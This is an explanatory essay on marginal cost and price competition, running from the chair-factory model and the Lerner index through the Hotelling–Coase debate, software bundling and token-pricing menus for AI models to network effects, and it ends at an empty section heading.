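# Marginal cost and price competition in software, service and AI markets

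## The textbook model of price and cost

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit of a product, such as a loaf of bread, a car or an answer from an AI model. Much of the economic theory of prices depends on it. Introductory courses teach a version in which many firms sell the same product, buyers choose the cheapest, and competition pushes the price down until it equals marginal cost. Economists developed this theory for goods such as corn, cloth and iron. Software firms, online platforms and companies that sell access to AI models also have costs and rivals, but their costs are distributed differently, and it is not obvious how much of the theory applies to them.

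### One factory's costs

Suppose a factory's total cost of making q chairs a day is C = 100 + q² dollars. The 100 is fixed cost, the rent and machinery the owner pays for no matter how many chairs the factory makes. The q² is variable cost, mostly wages and wood. Average cost is total cost divided by the number of chairs, or 100/q + q. Marginal cost is the rate at which total cost rises with output, which here is 2q.

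| Chairs a day | Total cost | Average cost | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $125 | $25.00 | $10 |
| 10 | $200 | $20.00 | $20 |
| 15 | $325 | $21.67 | $30 |
| 20 | $500 | $25.00 | $40 |

Marginal cost rises because the building and machines stay the same size while the owner tries to produce more with them. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a bakery that can make up to 120 loaves a day at €1.50 each. To make more, the owner must run the ovens overnight, and overtime wages and higher energy bills raise the cost of each additional loaf to €2.60.

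Average cost falls at first and then rises, so its curve is U-shaped. It falls at low output because each extra chair spreads the $100 of fixed cost over more chairs. It rises later because the increasing cost of labour and materials per chair outweighs that saving. Average cost reaches its minimum of $20 at ten chairs, where the fixed cost per chair (100/q) equals the labour and materials cost per chair (q). Marginal cost is also $20 at that point, because an extra chair lowers the average when it costs less than the average and raises it when it costs more.

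The analysis so far takes the size of the factory as given. Returns to scale describe how output changes when the owner can change every input. If doubling every input exactly doubles output, returns are constant; if output more than doubles, they are increasing. CORE Econ gives the example of a taxi firm that doubles its cars and drivers and more than doubles its trips, because a larger fleet reaches each customer sooner. Chair making has constant returns. A second identical factory doubles both output and total cost, so by adding factories the industry can supply any number of chairs at $20 each, but not for less.

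### Why the price ends at $20

How much a seller can charge depends on what buyers could buy instead. Two products are substitutes if buyers would readily take one in place of the other when the prices are similar. The price elasticity of demand, written ε, is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. If every factory's chairs are identical and buyers know it, a factory that charges a dollar more than its neighbours sells nothing, so the elasticity of demand for its chairs is in effect infinite. Economists call such a firm a price-taker because it can choose only how much to make.

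Suppose the market price is $30. At ten chairs a day, one more chair costs about $20 to make and brings in $30, so the owner makes it. The owner keeps adding chairs up to fifteen a day, where marginal cost reaches $30. A sixteenth would lose money. A price-taking firm therefore produces until marginal cost equals price. Fixed cost does not affect this decision, since the owner pays it either way, but it does affect whether the business is worth being in. At fifteen chairs a day, the factory takes in $450, spends $325 and keeps $125.

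Other people notice the $125. Suppose the town buys 1,200 − 20p chairs a day at price p. Each factory, following the rule, makes p/2 chairs a day, and the price has to settle where the factories' combined output equals the number of chairs the town buys.

| Factories | Price | Chairs per factory | Daily profit per factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $30.00 | 15 | $125 |
| 60 | $24.00 | 12 | $44 |
| 80 | $20.00 | 10 | $0 |
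| 100 | $17.14 | 8.6 | −$26.50 |

Newcomers have a reason to build when there are forty factories, but owners lose money when there are a hundred. Those owners may stay open for a while, because they would lose the whole $100 of fixed cost if they closed, but some will close when their leases run out. Factories stop opening and closing when there are eighty of them and the price is $20.

A firm that makes zero economic profit still earns its owners a return. Economic profit is what remains after subtracting all costs, including the opportunity cost of the owners' money, which is what that money could have earned in its best other use. CORE Econ's *Unit 7 The firm and its customers* uses the term normal profit for the return that investors need to hold shares in the firm, and counts it as a cost. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall likewise included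 in the cost of cloth the wool, coal and wages, wear on the machines, interest and insurance on the capital, and earnings for the people who ran the business and took the risks.

In this result, each owner's choice of output makes price equal *marginal* cost, while entry and exit make price equal *average* cost. Both can hold only at the bottom of the U-shaped average cost curve, where the two costs are equal. Without the U shape, the result fails. CORE Econ's other example is a car company with $80,000 of fixed cost and a constant marginal cost of $14,400 per car. Its average cost keeps falling as output rises but never reaches $14,400. If it priced its cars at marginal cost, it would lose $80,000 however many it sold.

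### When a firm can choose its price

That car company prices its cars above marginal cost because nobody else makes quite the same car. It can raise its price and lose only some of its customers, an ability economists call market power. In the example, to sell one more car, it must cut the price of every car by $400.

The company's most profitable price is $27,200, at which it sells 32 cars. To sell a 33rd, it would have to cut the price of every car to $26,800. The extra car would bring in $12,400 more than its marginal cost, but the company would lose $400 on each of the other 32, or $12,800 in total, so its profit would fall by $400. At 32 cars, the average cost is $16,900 and the profit is $329,600.

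The general rule comes from the same comparison. One more sale is a rise of 1/q in quantity, which takes a price cut of p/(εq). Spread over q units, that cut costs the firm p/ε. The extra sale earns p − c, where c is marginal cost. At the best price the gain and the loss balance, so p − c = p/ε, or

(p − c)/p = 1/ε

The left side is known as the Lerner index, after Abba Lerner, who proposed it as a measure of monopoly power in 1934, while still a graduate student. Rearranged, the rule gives the markup, price divided by marginal cost, as ε/(ε − 1). With an elasticity of 11 the markup is 1.1, with an elasticity of 5 it is 1.25, and with an elasticity of 2 the price is double the marginal cost. For the car company at its best price, ε is 2.125 and the markup is about 1.9. (An elasticity below one gives no sensible answer. A firm in that position could raise its price, sell less and take in more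 money, so it would already have done so.)

Real cars show the same pattern. CORE Econ reproduces estimates from a 1995 study of the American car market. The Mazda 323, which competed with many similar small cars, had an elasticity of 6.3 and a margin of 16 percent of its price. The Lexus LS400 had fewer close substitutes, an elasticity of 3.1 and a margin of 33 percent. These figures illustrate the rule more than they test it, because economists who estimate demand this way usually calculate margins from the elasticities rather than from carmakers' accounts.

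Under the Lerner rule, price depends on marginal cost but exceeds it for every firm whose elasticity is finite. The price-taking factory is the limiting case, where ε is so large that the gap disappears. Fixed cost does not affect the best price. If the car company's fixed cost rises by $1,000, its best price is still $27,200 and its profit falls by $1,000.

The gap between price and marginal cost matters even when the firm is only covering its bills, because it prevents some worthwhile sales. Elzinga and Mills recount in *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power* that Lerner shifted attention from the monopolist's profits to these lost sales. For example, somebody who would have paid $26,800 for a car that costs $14,400 to build goes without. This doesn't happen in CORE Econ's example of a competitive bread market, because at the equilibrium price of €2.00 the last buyer values the last loaf at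 exactly what it cost to make.

But this standard is harsh for a firm with large fixed costs, and Elzinga and Mills regard that as the index's most important limitation. They name software and pharmaceuticals as industries that spend most of their money up front, where marginal cost pricing is "neither feasible nor desirable". An American court reached much the same view in 1995. The Justice Department's expert had put the elasticity of demand for Kodak film at 2 and concluded that the film sold for twice its short-run marginal cost. The court accepted that such a gap could exist but declined to find market power, because short-run marginal cost left out enormous expenses of the film business.

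### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about whether "marginal cost pricing" applies to some industry tend to go in circles, because the phrase covers three different claims.

The least demanding assumption is that marginal cost exists and guides decisions. Both the chair factory and the car company satisfy it. It can fail if, for instance, nobody can say what a unit is or managers set prices by habit. It can also hold more loosely than the algebra suggests. Marshall observed that a producer seldom works out the cost of each small addition to output, and is more likely to ask whether a new product line or machine would be profitable, treating all the extra output as a single quantity.

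Another, much more demanding claim is that price equals marginal cost. It requires identical products, informed buyers, and sellers too small to move the price. The car company follows its marginal cost to the dollar, but its price does not equal that cost. Marshall did not expect the two to match closely even in the cloth trade. In his example, a bale has £100 of direct cost and a £100 share of general expenses. He thought its price in a slump would probably not fall much below £150, because each mill would rather leave looms idle than spoil the market by selling for little more than direct cost.

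The last is that firms compete mainly on price. Edward Chamberlin, who developed the theory of competition between differentiated products in the 1930s, complained that Lerner had put all the emphasis on price competition and neglected other kinds. Firms can also compete intensely through quality, design or advertising while price stays well above marginal cost. Lerner saw that such a firm might have a positive Lerner index but make no economic profit, because its price equals its average cost.

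If a company sells a program for fifty times what it costs to deliver a copy, that shows only that its price does not equal its marginal cost. The company may still know its marginal cost well, and it may be struggling to survive.

### The assumptions, and where they came from

Marshall usually gets the credit for the factory model, but he deserves perhaps half of it, because the U-shaped cost curve came from others. Keppler and Lallement, in *The Origins of the U-Shaped Average Cost Curve*, trace it to Enrico Barone and Francis Edgeworth before the First World War. Edgeworth drew his curve for a monopolist. The idea then passed through the work of Piero Sraffa and Arthur Pigou in the 1920s to a 1931 article by Jacob Viner, which became the standard version.

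Keppler and Lallement also argue that the finished model was never quite consistent. A firm with a sizeable fixed cost needs to be fairly large, but a firm has to be tiny relative to its market to take the price as given. The chair example avoids this conflict because eighty factories share the market. If a factory's average cost were lowest at 400 chairs a day instead of ten, a town that buys 800 a day would have room for only two factories, and neither would be a price-taker.

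The model therefore depends on assumptions about production and buyers, and surveys of how firms set prices have found that even in manufacturing, many firms never fitted the model. Five of these assumptions matter most for software, platforms and services.

- Marginal cost rises with output. Overtime and crowded machines see to this in a factory. A finished program costs almost nothing to copy, whether the copy is the tenth or the ten-millionth. An AI service is different again, because every request uses up computing time, and the cost of one more request may depend on whether machines are standing idle.

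- Scale advantages run out. Marshall did not take this for granted. He thought increasing returns acted "almost unopposed" in the more delicate branches of manufacturing, and that if a gifted founder kept his energy for a hundred years, he and one or two others would divide the whole trade between them. What saved competition was that founders age, like trees in a forest. He added that the big joint-stock companies of his day often stagnate but do not readily die. A software company can spread one development bill over the whole world, and a platform may become more useful with each person who joins, so here the forest may not renew itself.

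- Buyers have close substitutes. One farmer's wheat will do as well as another's. A firm that has kept its records in one program for ten years, or a person whose friends are all on one network, may find that a rival product of equal quality is no substitute at all.

- There is one price, charged to one group of buyers. Marshall assumed this openly, apart from differences in delivery costs. Software sellers often charge different customers different amounts for nearly the same code. Platforms serve two groups who need each other, and may charge one of them nothing: Facebook's users pay no fee, while advertisers pay to reach them. A comparison of price with marginal cost on one side alone can then mislead badly.

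- Output comes in units that anyone can count. Marshall noted that the widest markets are in goods that people can describe exactly, such as grain, which independent inspectors in America sorted into grades so that a buyer could order it unseen. At the other extreme he put clothes made to fit one customer. Much of the service economy sits near the tailor's end. AI companies do meter their product, in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. But a thousand tokens may hold a correct diagnosis or a wrong one, and the bill is the same.

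## Theory of goods that are costly to create and cheap to copy

A chair factory that sells at marginal cost can still pay its rent, because marginal cost rises with output. The price equals the cost of the last, most expensive chair, so the earlier chairs sell for more than they cost to make. Every copy of a computer program costs the same to supply, so if that cost is $1 and the price is $1, no copy contributes anything towards the cost of writing the program.

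### One program at three prices

Suppose a firm spends $10 million writing a program and then $1 per copy on payment fees, hosting and support. Demand is Q = 1,000,000 − 10,000P, so a million people would take the program if it were free and nobody would pay $100.

| Price | Copies sold | Profit | Consumer surplus | Lost surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 990,000 | −$10.0 million | $49.0 million | $0 |
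| $12.42 | 875,800 | $0 | $38.4 million | $0.65 million |
| $50.50 | 495,000 | $14.5 million | $12.3 million | $12.3 million |

Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. Lost surplus is the value lost when people who would pay more than the $1 cost of a copy go without one. On a graph, it is a triangle with height P − 1 and base 10,000(P − 1), the number of lost sales, so its area is 5,000(P − 1)².

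The firm breaks even when the margins on all its copies add up to $10 million, or (P − 1)(1,000,000 − 10,000P) = 10,000,000. This happens at two prices, about $12.42 and $88.58. At the higher price, the roughly 114,000 people who value the product most cover its full cost. The most profitable price is $50.50, halfway between the marginal cost of $1 and the $100 at which demand falls to zero. The Lerner rule gives the same answer, since the elasticity of demand at that price is about 1.02.

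Lost surplus grows with the square of the gap between price and marginal cost. Charging just enough to cover the cost of the program therefore loses fairly little surplus, while charging the most profitable price loses about nineteen times as much. Both prices are far above marginal cost, so the size of the markup alone is a poor measure of the loss.

In the chair market, new factories pushed the price down to the lowest possible average cost. In the software market, a second firm would have to spend another $10 million writing an equivalent program. If the two firms split the market and each just broke even, the price would have to be $29.28, more than double what one firm needs to break even. Three firms could not all cover their costs at any single price. If the two programs were identical, the price would soon fall below $29.28, because each firm could gain by undercutting the other as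 long as a copy sold for more than $1. A firm that expects this price war will not write the second program, and may not write the first. Copyright, differences between products and the trouble of switching help keep the price up.

### Hotelling, Coase and who should pay

Economists argued about this problem long before anyone sold software. Their examples were bridges, railways and power stations.

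Hotelling (1938), in *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation*, argued that welfare is greatest with "the sale of everything at marginal cost". He objected to the new toll bridges around New York because one more crossing of an uncrowded bridge costs almost nothing, so a toll turns people away without saving anything. He wanted utilities and railways to charge marginal cost, and the government to pay their fixed costs from taxes on incomes, inheritances and land. A year later, in *The Relation of Prices to Marginal Costs in an Optimum System*, he wrote of the "revolutionary implications" for electric power and railways. Lerner argued for the same policy.

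Ronald Coase replied in *The Marginal Cost Controversy* (1946) that Hotelling and Lerner had considered only two options, pricing at marginal cost and pricing at average cost, when a seller can also charge in two parts. In his example, customers live on separate roads that run out from a central market, and the cost of a carrier's trip to a customer doesn't depend on how much is on the cart. Coase would charge the customer a fixed sum for the trip plus the market price for each unit of goods. The customer can then buy more at marginal cost, and nobody else has to pay for the trip.

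Under Hotelling's scheme taxpayers would pay for carriage, so Coase expected people to choose where to live as if it were free. He saw no reason why those who buy few such goods should subsidise those who buy many. The taxes also do damage, since an income tax discourages work, as Hotelling conceded. Coase worried too that if customers never face the full cost of a railway, nobody finds out whether they would have paid it, and the government knows less when it decides on the next one. He made this point again in *The Theory of Public Utility Pricing and Its Application* (Coase, 1970).

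Regulators of public utilities largely accepted Coase's view. But the dispute returned when economists proposed that governments reward the developers of drugs, software and recordings so that these products could be sold at marginal cost. Duffy (2004) used Coase's arguments against these proposals in *The Marginal Cost Controversy in Intellectual Property*. He argued that if software were sold at marginal cost, a firm deciding whether to computerise a task would count its clerks' wages in full but leave out most of the cost of creating the software, so it would replace too many clerks.

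This doesn't fully settle the question for software. Each of Coase's roads serves one customer, who can be charged for the trip, whereas the $10 million program serves all its buyers and no part of its cost can be attributed to any one of them. Coase deliberately set such common costs aside, and asked at the end of his article whether Hotelling's solution might be right for them. He also accepted that where two-part pricing is impossible, neither a subsidy nor average-cost pricing is clearly better. Torregrosa (1998), in *Financing a Nationalized Monopoly*, later showed that a subsidy can be better than average-cost pricing even when the tax that funds it distorts people's choices.

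The value of subsidizing the program depends heavily on the price the firm would otherwise charge. If that price is $12.42, a $10 million subsidy that lowered it to $1 would recover $0.65 million of lost surplus, so it would be worthwhile only if each dollar of tax did less than 6.5 cents of damage elsewhere. If the firm would otherwise charge $50.50, the same subsidy would recover $12.3 million and would be worthwhile even if each dollar of tax did a dollar of damage. Both calculations assume that the government knows the demand curve, which Coase doubted.

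A firm with several products and no subsidy has to decide which of them should bear the fixed cost. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, solved a similar problem for taxes in 1927, and economists later applied his answer to prices:

(pᵢ − cᵢ)/pᵢ = k/εᵢ

Here pᵢ, cᵢ and εᵢ are the price, marginal cost and demand elasticity of product i. The number k is between zero and one, is the same for every product, and is just large enough for the firm to break even. The formula assumes that the price of one product does not affect demand for the others. If k is 0.5, the margin is 10 percent of the price for a product with an elasticity of 5 and 25 percent for one with an elasticity of 2.

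Every price rise brings in some money and loses some worthwhile sales. If raising a dollar from product A lost more surplus than raising it from product B, the firm could reduce the loss by lowering A's price and raising B's. At the best prices, the surplus lost per dollar raised is therefore the same for all products, which happens when margin times elasticity is the same for all of them.

When k equals one, the formula becomes the Lerner rule, so a monopolist and a Ramsey planner would charge the larger margins to the same buyers and differ only in how large those margins are. For the program, k is about 0.13 at the break-even price. The Ramsey rule is uncomfortable because the people with the fewest alternatives, such as patients who need one particular drug, pay the largest margins.

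### Ideas as non-rival goods

Economists call a good non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. A program stays non-rival however many people use it, unlike a bridge, which eventually fills up with traffic. Duffy regards non-rivalry as the same thing as zero marginal cost. He points out that one could just as well imagine that each use destroys a copy and a new one immediately appears for free.

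Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that once somebody has made a discovery, everyone who can use it should have it for the cost of passing it on. But at that price, no firm could earn back what it spent on research. Patents encourage research but restrict the use of its results, and Arrow favoured having the government or some other agency pay for invention. He also noted that information is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to buy it.

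Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on non-rival ideas in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). The chair factory illustrates his argument. A second factory can use the same chair design as the first, so building it doubles output. Building it and also improving the design more than doubles output. Production therefore has constant returns to scale when only the factories are counted as inputs, but increasing returns when the design is counted too.

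This creates a problem if every firm takes the market price as given. If a firm with constant returns pays for each worker and machine at the value of what the last one adds to output, those payments use up all its revenue and leave nothing for the designer. Romer concluded that people will develop new designs for profit only if some firms sell above marginal cost, and he gave the firms in his theory market power over the goods that embody their designs. Prices above marginal cost are therefore a normal part of growth in his theory, but this does not establish how far above marginal cost they need to be.

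### Versions, subscriptions and bundles

The firm with the $10 million program can earn more than it does at a single price of $50.50 if it can charge different people different prices. Suppose it sells a full version at $67 to people who value the program at $67 or more, and a limited version at $34 to people who value it between $34 and $67. It sells 330,000 copies of each. After paying the $1 cost of each copy, it has $32.7 million to put towards the fixed cost, compared with $24.5 million at a single price. Lost surplus falls from $12.3 million to $5.4 million because 165,000 more people get the program.

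If the program had cost $30 million to write, no single price would have covered that cost, but these two prices together would have. Coase similarly argued that a railway or utility service is sometimes worth more to its users than it costs, but the seller can cover that cost only by charging different users different prices.

It is hard to keep customers who would pay $67 from buying the $34 version, because the firm usually can't tell who values the program highly. So it strips the $34 version of features that heavy users need and casual users hardly miss, even though removing them may cost money.

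A subscription with unlimited use is close to Coase's two-part price. The customer pays a fixed sum for access and nothing for each additional use, which costs the seller almost nothing to supply. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1999), in *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Information Goods*, described subscriptions, site licences and bundles as related methods. A subscription combines a customer's uses over time, a site licence combines many users in one organisation, and a bundle combines different products.

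Bundling can raise revenue even when each buyer pays the same price. Suppose Ann would pay $120 for a word processor and $100 for a spreadsheet, Ben would pay $100 for the word processor and $120 for the spreadsheet, and copies cost nothing. If the firm sells the programs separately, its best price is $100 for each. Both people buy both programs, and the firm takes in $400. But each person values the pair at $220, so a bundle at that price brings in $440. Both buyers get the same programs either way, so the extra $40 is consumer surplus transferred to the firm.

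The gain depends on Ann and Ben having different tastes. If Ann valued each program at $120 and Ben valued each at $100, the best bundle would earn $400, the same as separate sales. The gain also depends on copies being cheap. If tastes differed but every copy cost $110 to supply, the firm could sell each program separately for $120 to the person who valued it more, for a total profit of $20. A $220 bundle would make no profit, because it would give each person one program worth less to them than it cost to supply.

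Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1999), in *Bundling Information Goods*, extended the idea to very large bundles. Their result relies on the law of large numbers, which makes the total value a person places on many unrelated items much easier to predict than the value they place on any one item.

A hypothetical site has 100 articles that cost nothing to copy. Each reader's value for an article is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1, and is independent of their value for the others. If the site sells articles singly, its best price is 50 cents. The average reader then buys half of them, and the site earns $25 per reader. All 100 articles together are worth $50 to the average reader, and about 96 readers in 100 value them at more than $45, so a bundle at $45 earns about $43 per reader. Lost surplus falls from $12.50 per reader to about $2, and consumer surplus falls from $12.50 to about $5.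 As the bundle grows, the seller can collect nearly all the value, with little lost, but Bakos and Brynjolfsson acknowledged that buyers' surplus shrinks.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson found bundling most attractive when marginal costs are very low, demand for the goods is only weakly correlated, and the goods are worth similar amounts to buyers. If one item is worth far more than the rest, the bundle's value is about as hard to predict as that item's. If some people like everything and others like nothing, adding items doesn't make the total value more predictable either.

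In *Bundling and Competition on the Internet*, Bakos and Brynjolfsson (2000) later extended the model to markets with competing sellers. They called the advantage of a large bundle an economy of aggregation. A firm can become dominant simply because it has more items to bundle. This advantage does not require network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, or lower production costs for large firms.

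### Did digital goods change the laws of economics?

In the late 1990s, economists disagreed about whether goods that are costly to create and cheap to copy had produced a new kind of economy or were new products that an old theory could explain. DeLong and Froomkin (1999) argued in *Speculative Microeconomics for Tomorrow's Economy* that digital technology was weakening the case for markets itself. In their view, Adam Smith's argument for the invisible hand implicitly assumes that sellers can keep out people who don't pay (excludability), that serving two million people costs at least twice as much as serving one million (rivalry), and that buyers know what they need and what they are buying (transparency).

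Their example for rivalry was a program that costs $10 million to create. A price above marginal cost shuts out people who ought to have a copy, and a price equal to marginal cost bankrupts the producer. They added that competition is less certain to help here than in the market for pins, because rivals duplicate each other's work and may deliberately make their products incompatible.

DeLong and Froomkin use broadcast television as an example of a market without excludability. The networks could not charge viewers, so they charged advertisers for the viewers' attention. DeLong and Froomkin compare a programme that fascinates 500,000 people with one that 30 million people find slightly better than watching nothing. The smaller audience might be willing to pay more in total, but advertisers will pay more to reach the larger one.

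Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian took the traditionalist side in *Information Rules* (1998), a business strategy book that used standard economics to explain pricing, standards wars and lock-in, which occurs when customers would find it costly to switch to another product. O'Reilly's *Information Economics* quotes the traditionalists' position as "Technology changes. Economic laws do not."

They were right about how sellers behave. The $50.50 price follows from the same rule as the price of a car, and versions and bundles are forms of price discrimination that railways used before computers existed. Hotelling and Coase had already argued over the pricing dilemma in detail. Even the new online markets partly supported the old model. By March 1997, a third of the shops targeted by BargainFinder, an early program that compared the prices of music CDs, had blocked it, but some of them later gave in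 and others asked to join. One copy of a CD is as good as another, and DeLong and Froomkin themselves expected comparison programs to push sellers of such goods towards competing on price alone.

But that is a claim about how firms choose prices. DeLong and Froomkin were mainly asking whether the resulting prices serve the public well, and an unchanged rule for maximising profit doesn't answer that. They had the better argument on this point, because the proof that competitive markets are efficient requires price-taking firms that can cover their costs at marginal-cost prices, and a firm selling a non-rival good with a large fixed cost can't.

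They overstated the dilemma by assuming that the seller charges one price per copy, an assumption Coase had pointed out in Hotelling's work. A large bundle can cover its costs and still reach nearly everyone who values its contents. But it leaves buyers little of the benefit, so the problem becomes the seller's market power more than people going without copies they value.

Their forecast about excludability has also proved only partly right. They pointed to broken copy protection on DVDs and to software buyers who had rejected protected disks. Many software firms have since avoided the problem by running the program on their own computers and selling access to it. A customer who stops paying can no longer log in and has no copy to pass on.

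The concern about transparency has held up better. Someone choosing a software suite wants to know how good the support will be, which upgrades are coming and whether the company will survive, but can't learn any of this from the box. DeLong and Froomkin saw free trials and public test versions as responses to this problem. Eudora, an email program, had a free version and a paid "Pro" version, so people could learn on the free one and upgrade without changing their habits. Free versions therefore separate casual users from those who will pay, and let people find out what they would be paying for.

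### Price menus for AI models

An AI model's trained parameters are non-rival, since any number of computers can run copies of them. But each request costs the seller money, so a seller that offers unlimited use may lose money on its heaviest users.

In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) worked out the most profitable way to price such a product. They assume a single seller that has already trained its model. Each buyer has many tasks and knows how much accuracy is worth on each, while the seller knows only how these values vary across buyers. Accuracy improves, with diminishing returns, as the buyer uses more input tokens, output tokens and tokens for fine-tuning the model to a particular kind of work. Every type of token has a constant, positive marginal cost.

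In their main case, accuracy on a task is xᵅyᵝ(b + z)ᵞ, where x, y and z are the amounts of the three types of token, b is the quality of the model without fine-tuning, and α, β and γ are positive and add up to less than one. With this formula, if a buyer has s tasks that are each worth w, the seller only needs to know the index θ = w·s^(1−α−β). A law firm with a few valuable questions and a shop with many less valuable ones may have the same θ and choose the same plan.

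The best menu is a set of plans, each with an upfront fee and a price per token. The price per token is marginal cost multiplied by

m(θ) = θ / [θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)]

where F(θ) is the share of buyers whose index is below θ, and f(θ) is the density of buyers at θ. The seller makes tokens expensive on the small plans mainly to stop big customers from choosing them. This costs the seller some sales to small customers, so it pays most where there are many buyers above θ and few at θ. Nobody is above the largest buyer, for whom m equals one and tokens sell at marginal cost.

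Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which w and s are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one, α, β and γ are each one quarter, b is one, and every token costs 0.125. Working out their formulas for four buyers gives these plans, in arbitrary units of money and tokens:

| Buyer's index θ | Upfront fee | Price per token | Markup per token | Tokens bought | Average paid per token |
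|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 0.417 |
| 0.67 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 0.250 |
| 0.80 | 0.288 | 0.143 | 1.14 | 10.5 | 0.170 |
| 1.00 | 0.708 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 47.0 | 0.140 |

The phrase "higher markups for more intensive users" in the paper's abstract is confusing, because larger users pay a higher upfront fee and more in total but a lower markup per token. Buyers with an index below one third, who make up five ninths of the market in this example, get no plan, though all of them would buy some tokens at marginal cost. So a positive marginal cost doesn't prevent lost sales. Training costs aren't in the calculation, so the seller gives up these sales here to protect its revenue from large buyers.

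*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, revised March 2026) describes a menu of prepaid budgets. The buyer spends the budget on tokens that the seller prices at marginal cost, and the seller profits by charging more for the budget than the tokens cost to supply. In the example, the buyer with an index of 0.5 would pay 0.208 for tokens that cost 0.0625. Someone who looked only at the price per token inside the plan would see no markup.

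Competition changes the menu for some buyers more than others. In Bergemann and colleagues' slides on the same model, a leading seller faces cheaper rivals that sell tokens at marginal cost, as firms offering open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, might. The lowest-value buyers use only the cheap model. The leader sells middle-value buyers just enough that they have no reason to add tokens from a rival, and treats its highest-value buyers as it would without rivals. The result assumes that fine-tuning does not improve the cheap model.

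In *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), Smolin compares the theory with actual pricing plans. Monthly subscriptions with different usage limits look much like the theory's menu, but developers mostly pay a flat price per token with no upfront fee. Smolin interprets this as a sign that firms are putting growth ahead of short-term profit, though strong competition for developers could also produce flat prices. The theory explains menus by assuming that the seller wants profit, and flat prices by assuming that it wants growth, so supporting it requires separate evidence of what the seller wants.

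The model also lets buyers decide how many tokens to use. When an AI model reasons at length before answering, the seller often sets the default amount of reasoning, and the customer pays for it. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) studies a seller who chooses both a price per token and a default amount of reasoning. More reasoning can improve accuracy, but it costs more and takes longer. Users can keep the default, change it or leave. If changing it takes no effort, everyone who stays gets the amount that suits them best, whatever the default. The default affects how much reasoning they buy only if they value not having to adjust it.

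## Theory of platforms that serve several groups of users

Unlike the programs in the examples so far, messaging services and payment cards have network effects, meaning that they are useful only if other people use them too. Network effects can let one firm take a whole market even when rival products are just as good, and they can make it profitable to charge some people less than they cost to serve.

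### How a network changes what counts as a substitute

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, described several sources of network effects. The effect is direct for telephones, because each new subscriber is one more person to call. It is indirect for computers, because programmers write more software for a type of computer when more people own it. Even cars have some network effect. Foreign carmakers at first sold fewer cars because buyers knew that their repair networks were thin.

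In Katz and Shapiro's model, a person would pay r + v(n) for a product. Here r is the person's own interest in it and v(n) is the value of a network of n users, which is the same for everyone. If two firms sell otherwise identical products at prices p₁ and p₂, both can find buyers only if

p₁ − v(n₁) = p₂ − v(n₂)

If the larger network is worth $20 to each user and the smaller one $5, the smaller firm has to charge $15 less for users to treat the two products as substitutes.

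People often have to choose a network before they know how large each one will be, so Katz and Shapiro look for outcomes in which everyone's expectations prove correct. In one example, a messaging service costs nothing to run. If it had no other users, the keenest person would pay $12 for it, and the amount people would pay falls by $1 with each further thousand people, until some would not want it even for free. A network of n thousand users adds 5√n dollars to what everyone would pay. If all firms together sign up N thousand people, a firm with n thousand of them can charge 12 − N + 5√n dollars.

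Each firm decides how many users to sign up, taking expectations and its rival's number of users as given. Signing up another thousand users would lower the price for all its users by $1, so the firm stops growing when its number of users, in thousands, equals its price in dollars.

| Market | Users per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 16,000 | $16.00 | $256,000 | $128,000 |
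| Two incompatible firms | 9,000 | $9.00 | $81,000 | $162,000 |
| Two compatible firms | 12,250 | $12.25 | $150,000 | $300,000 |

If the services are incompatible, this market can end up with either one firm or two. When people expect a newcomer to have no users, the most it can charge is $12 − $16 = −$4, so it would have to pay people to join. It therefore stays out, as people expected. A market tips when one network's lead attracts more users until that network has nearly all of them.

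One firm can keep this whole market only if no user values the service itself, apart from its network, at more than $25. Above that, enough people would choose a newcomer's product for its own sake. Tipping therefore depends on how strong network effects are compared with the product's value without them. Large fixed costs can also limit the number of firms, but Katz and Shapiro point out that network effects differ because many networks can survive if people expect them to.

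If the two services are compatible, users of one can message users of the other. The price is higher than with two incompatible firms, but people are better off because each can reach 24,500 users instead of 9,000. Two small firms would each gain $69,000 from compatibility, while a firm with the whole market would lose $106,000. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would raise total welfare. With ten compatible firms the price would fall to about $3.95, and with more it would approach the marginal cost of zero, as in the textbook model.

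### Switching costs and multihoming

Switching costs are what a customer loses by changing supplier, such as the time it takes to move records and retrain staff. They differ from network effects, which discourage people from leaving because their friends or colleagues are staying. If everyone moved together, they would keep the benefits of the network, but each person would still bear the switching cost.

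In a simple example, accounting software costs $10 a year to supply, and customers need it for two years and would lose $30 by changing supplier after the first. In the second year, the supplier can charge $40 even if a rival offers an identical program for $10. Firms expect this $30 profit, so competition for new customers pushes the first year's price down to −$20. The customer pays $20 over the two years, equal to the cost of supply. If firms cannot charge less than zero, they give away the first year and make a profit of $20 per customer over the two years. Comparing price with marginal cost in either year alone would be misleading.

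Multihoming means using several competing suppliers or platforms at once, as many developers do with AI models. It makes tipping less likely, since a newcomer only has to be worth adding to what people already use.

Multihoming by one group also affects whether the other group can treat the platforms as substitutes. If every shopper carries only one payment card, a shop has to accept all the cards or lose customers, so the cards are not substitutes to the shop. If most shoppers carry two, the shop can refuse the more expensive one.

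Armstrong and Wright, in *Two-sided Markets, Competitive Bottlenecks and Exclusive Contracts*, studied a market in which buyers see the platforms as different and sellers see them as alike. The platforms compete by subsidising buyers. Sellers join several platforms to reach those buyers and keep none of the gains from trade.

### Two prices for one transaction

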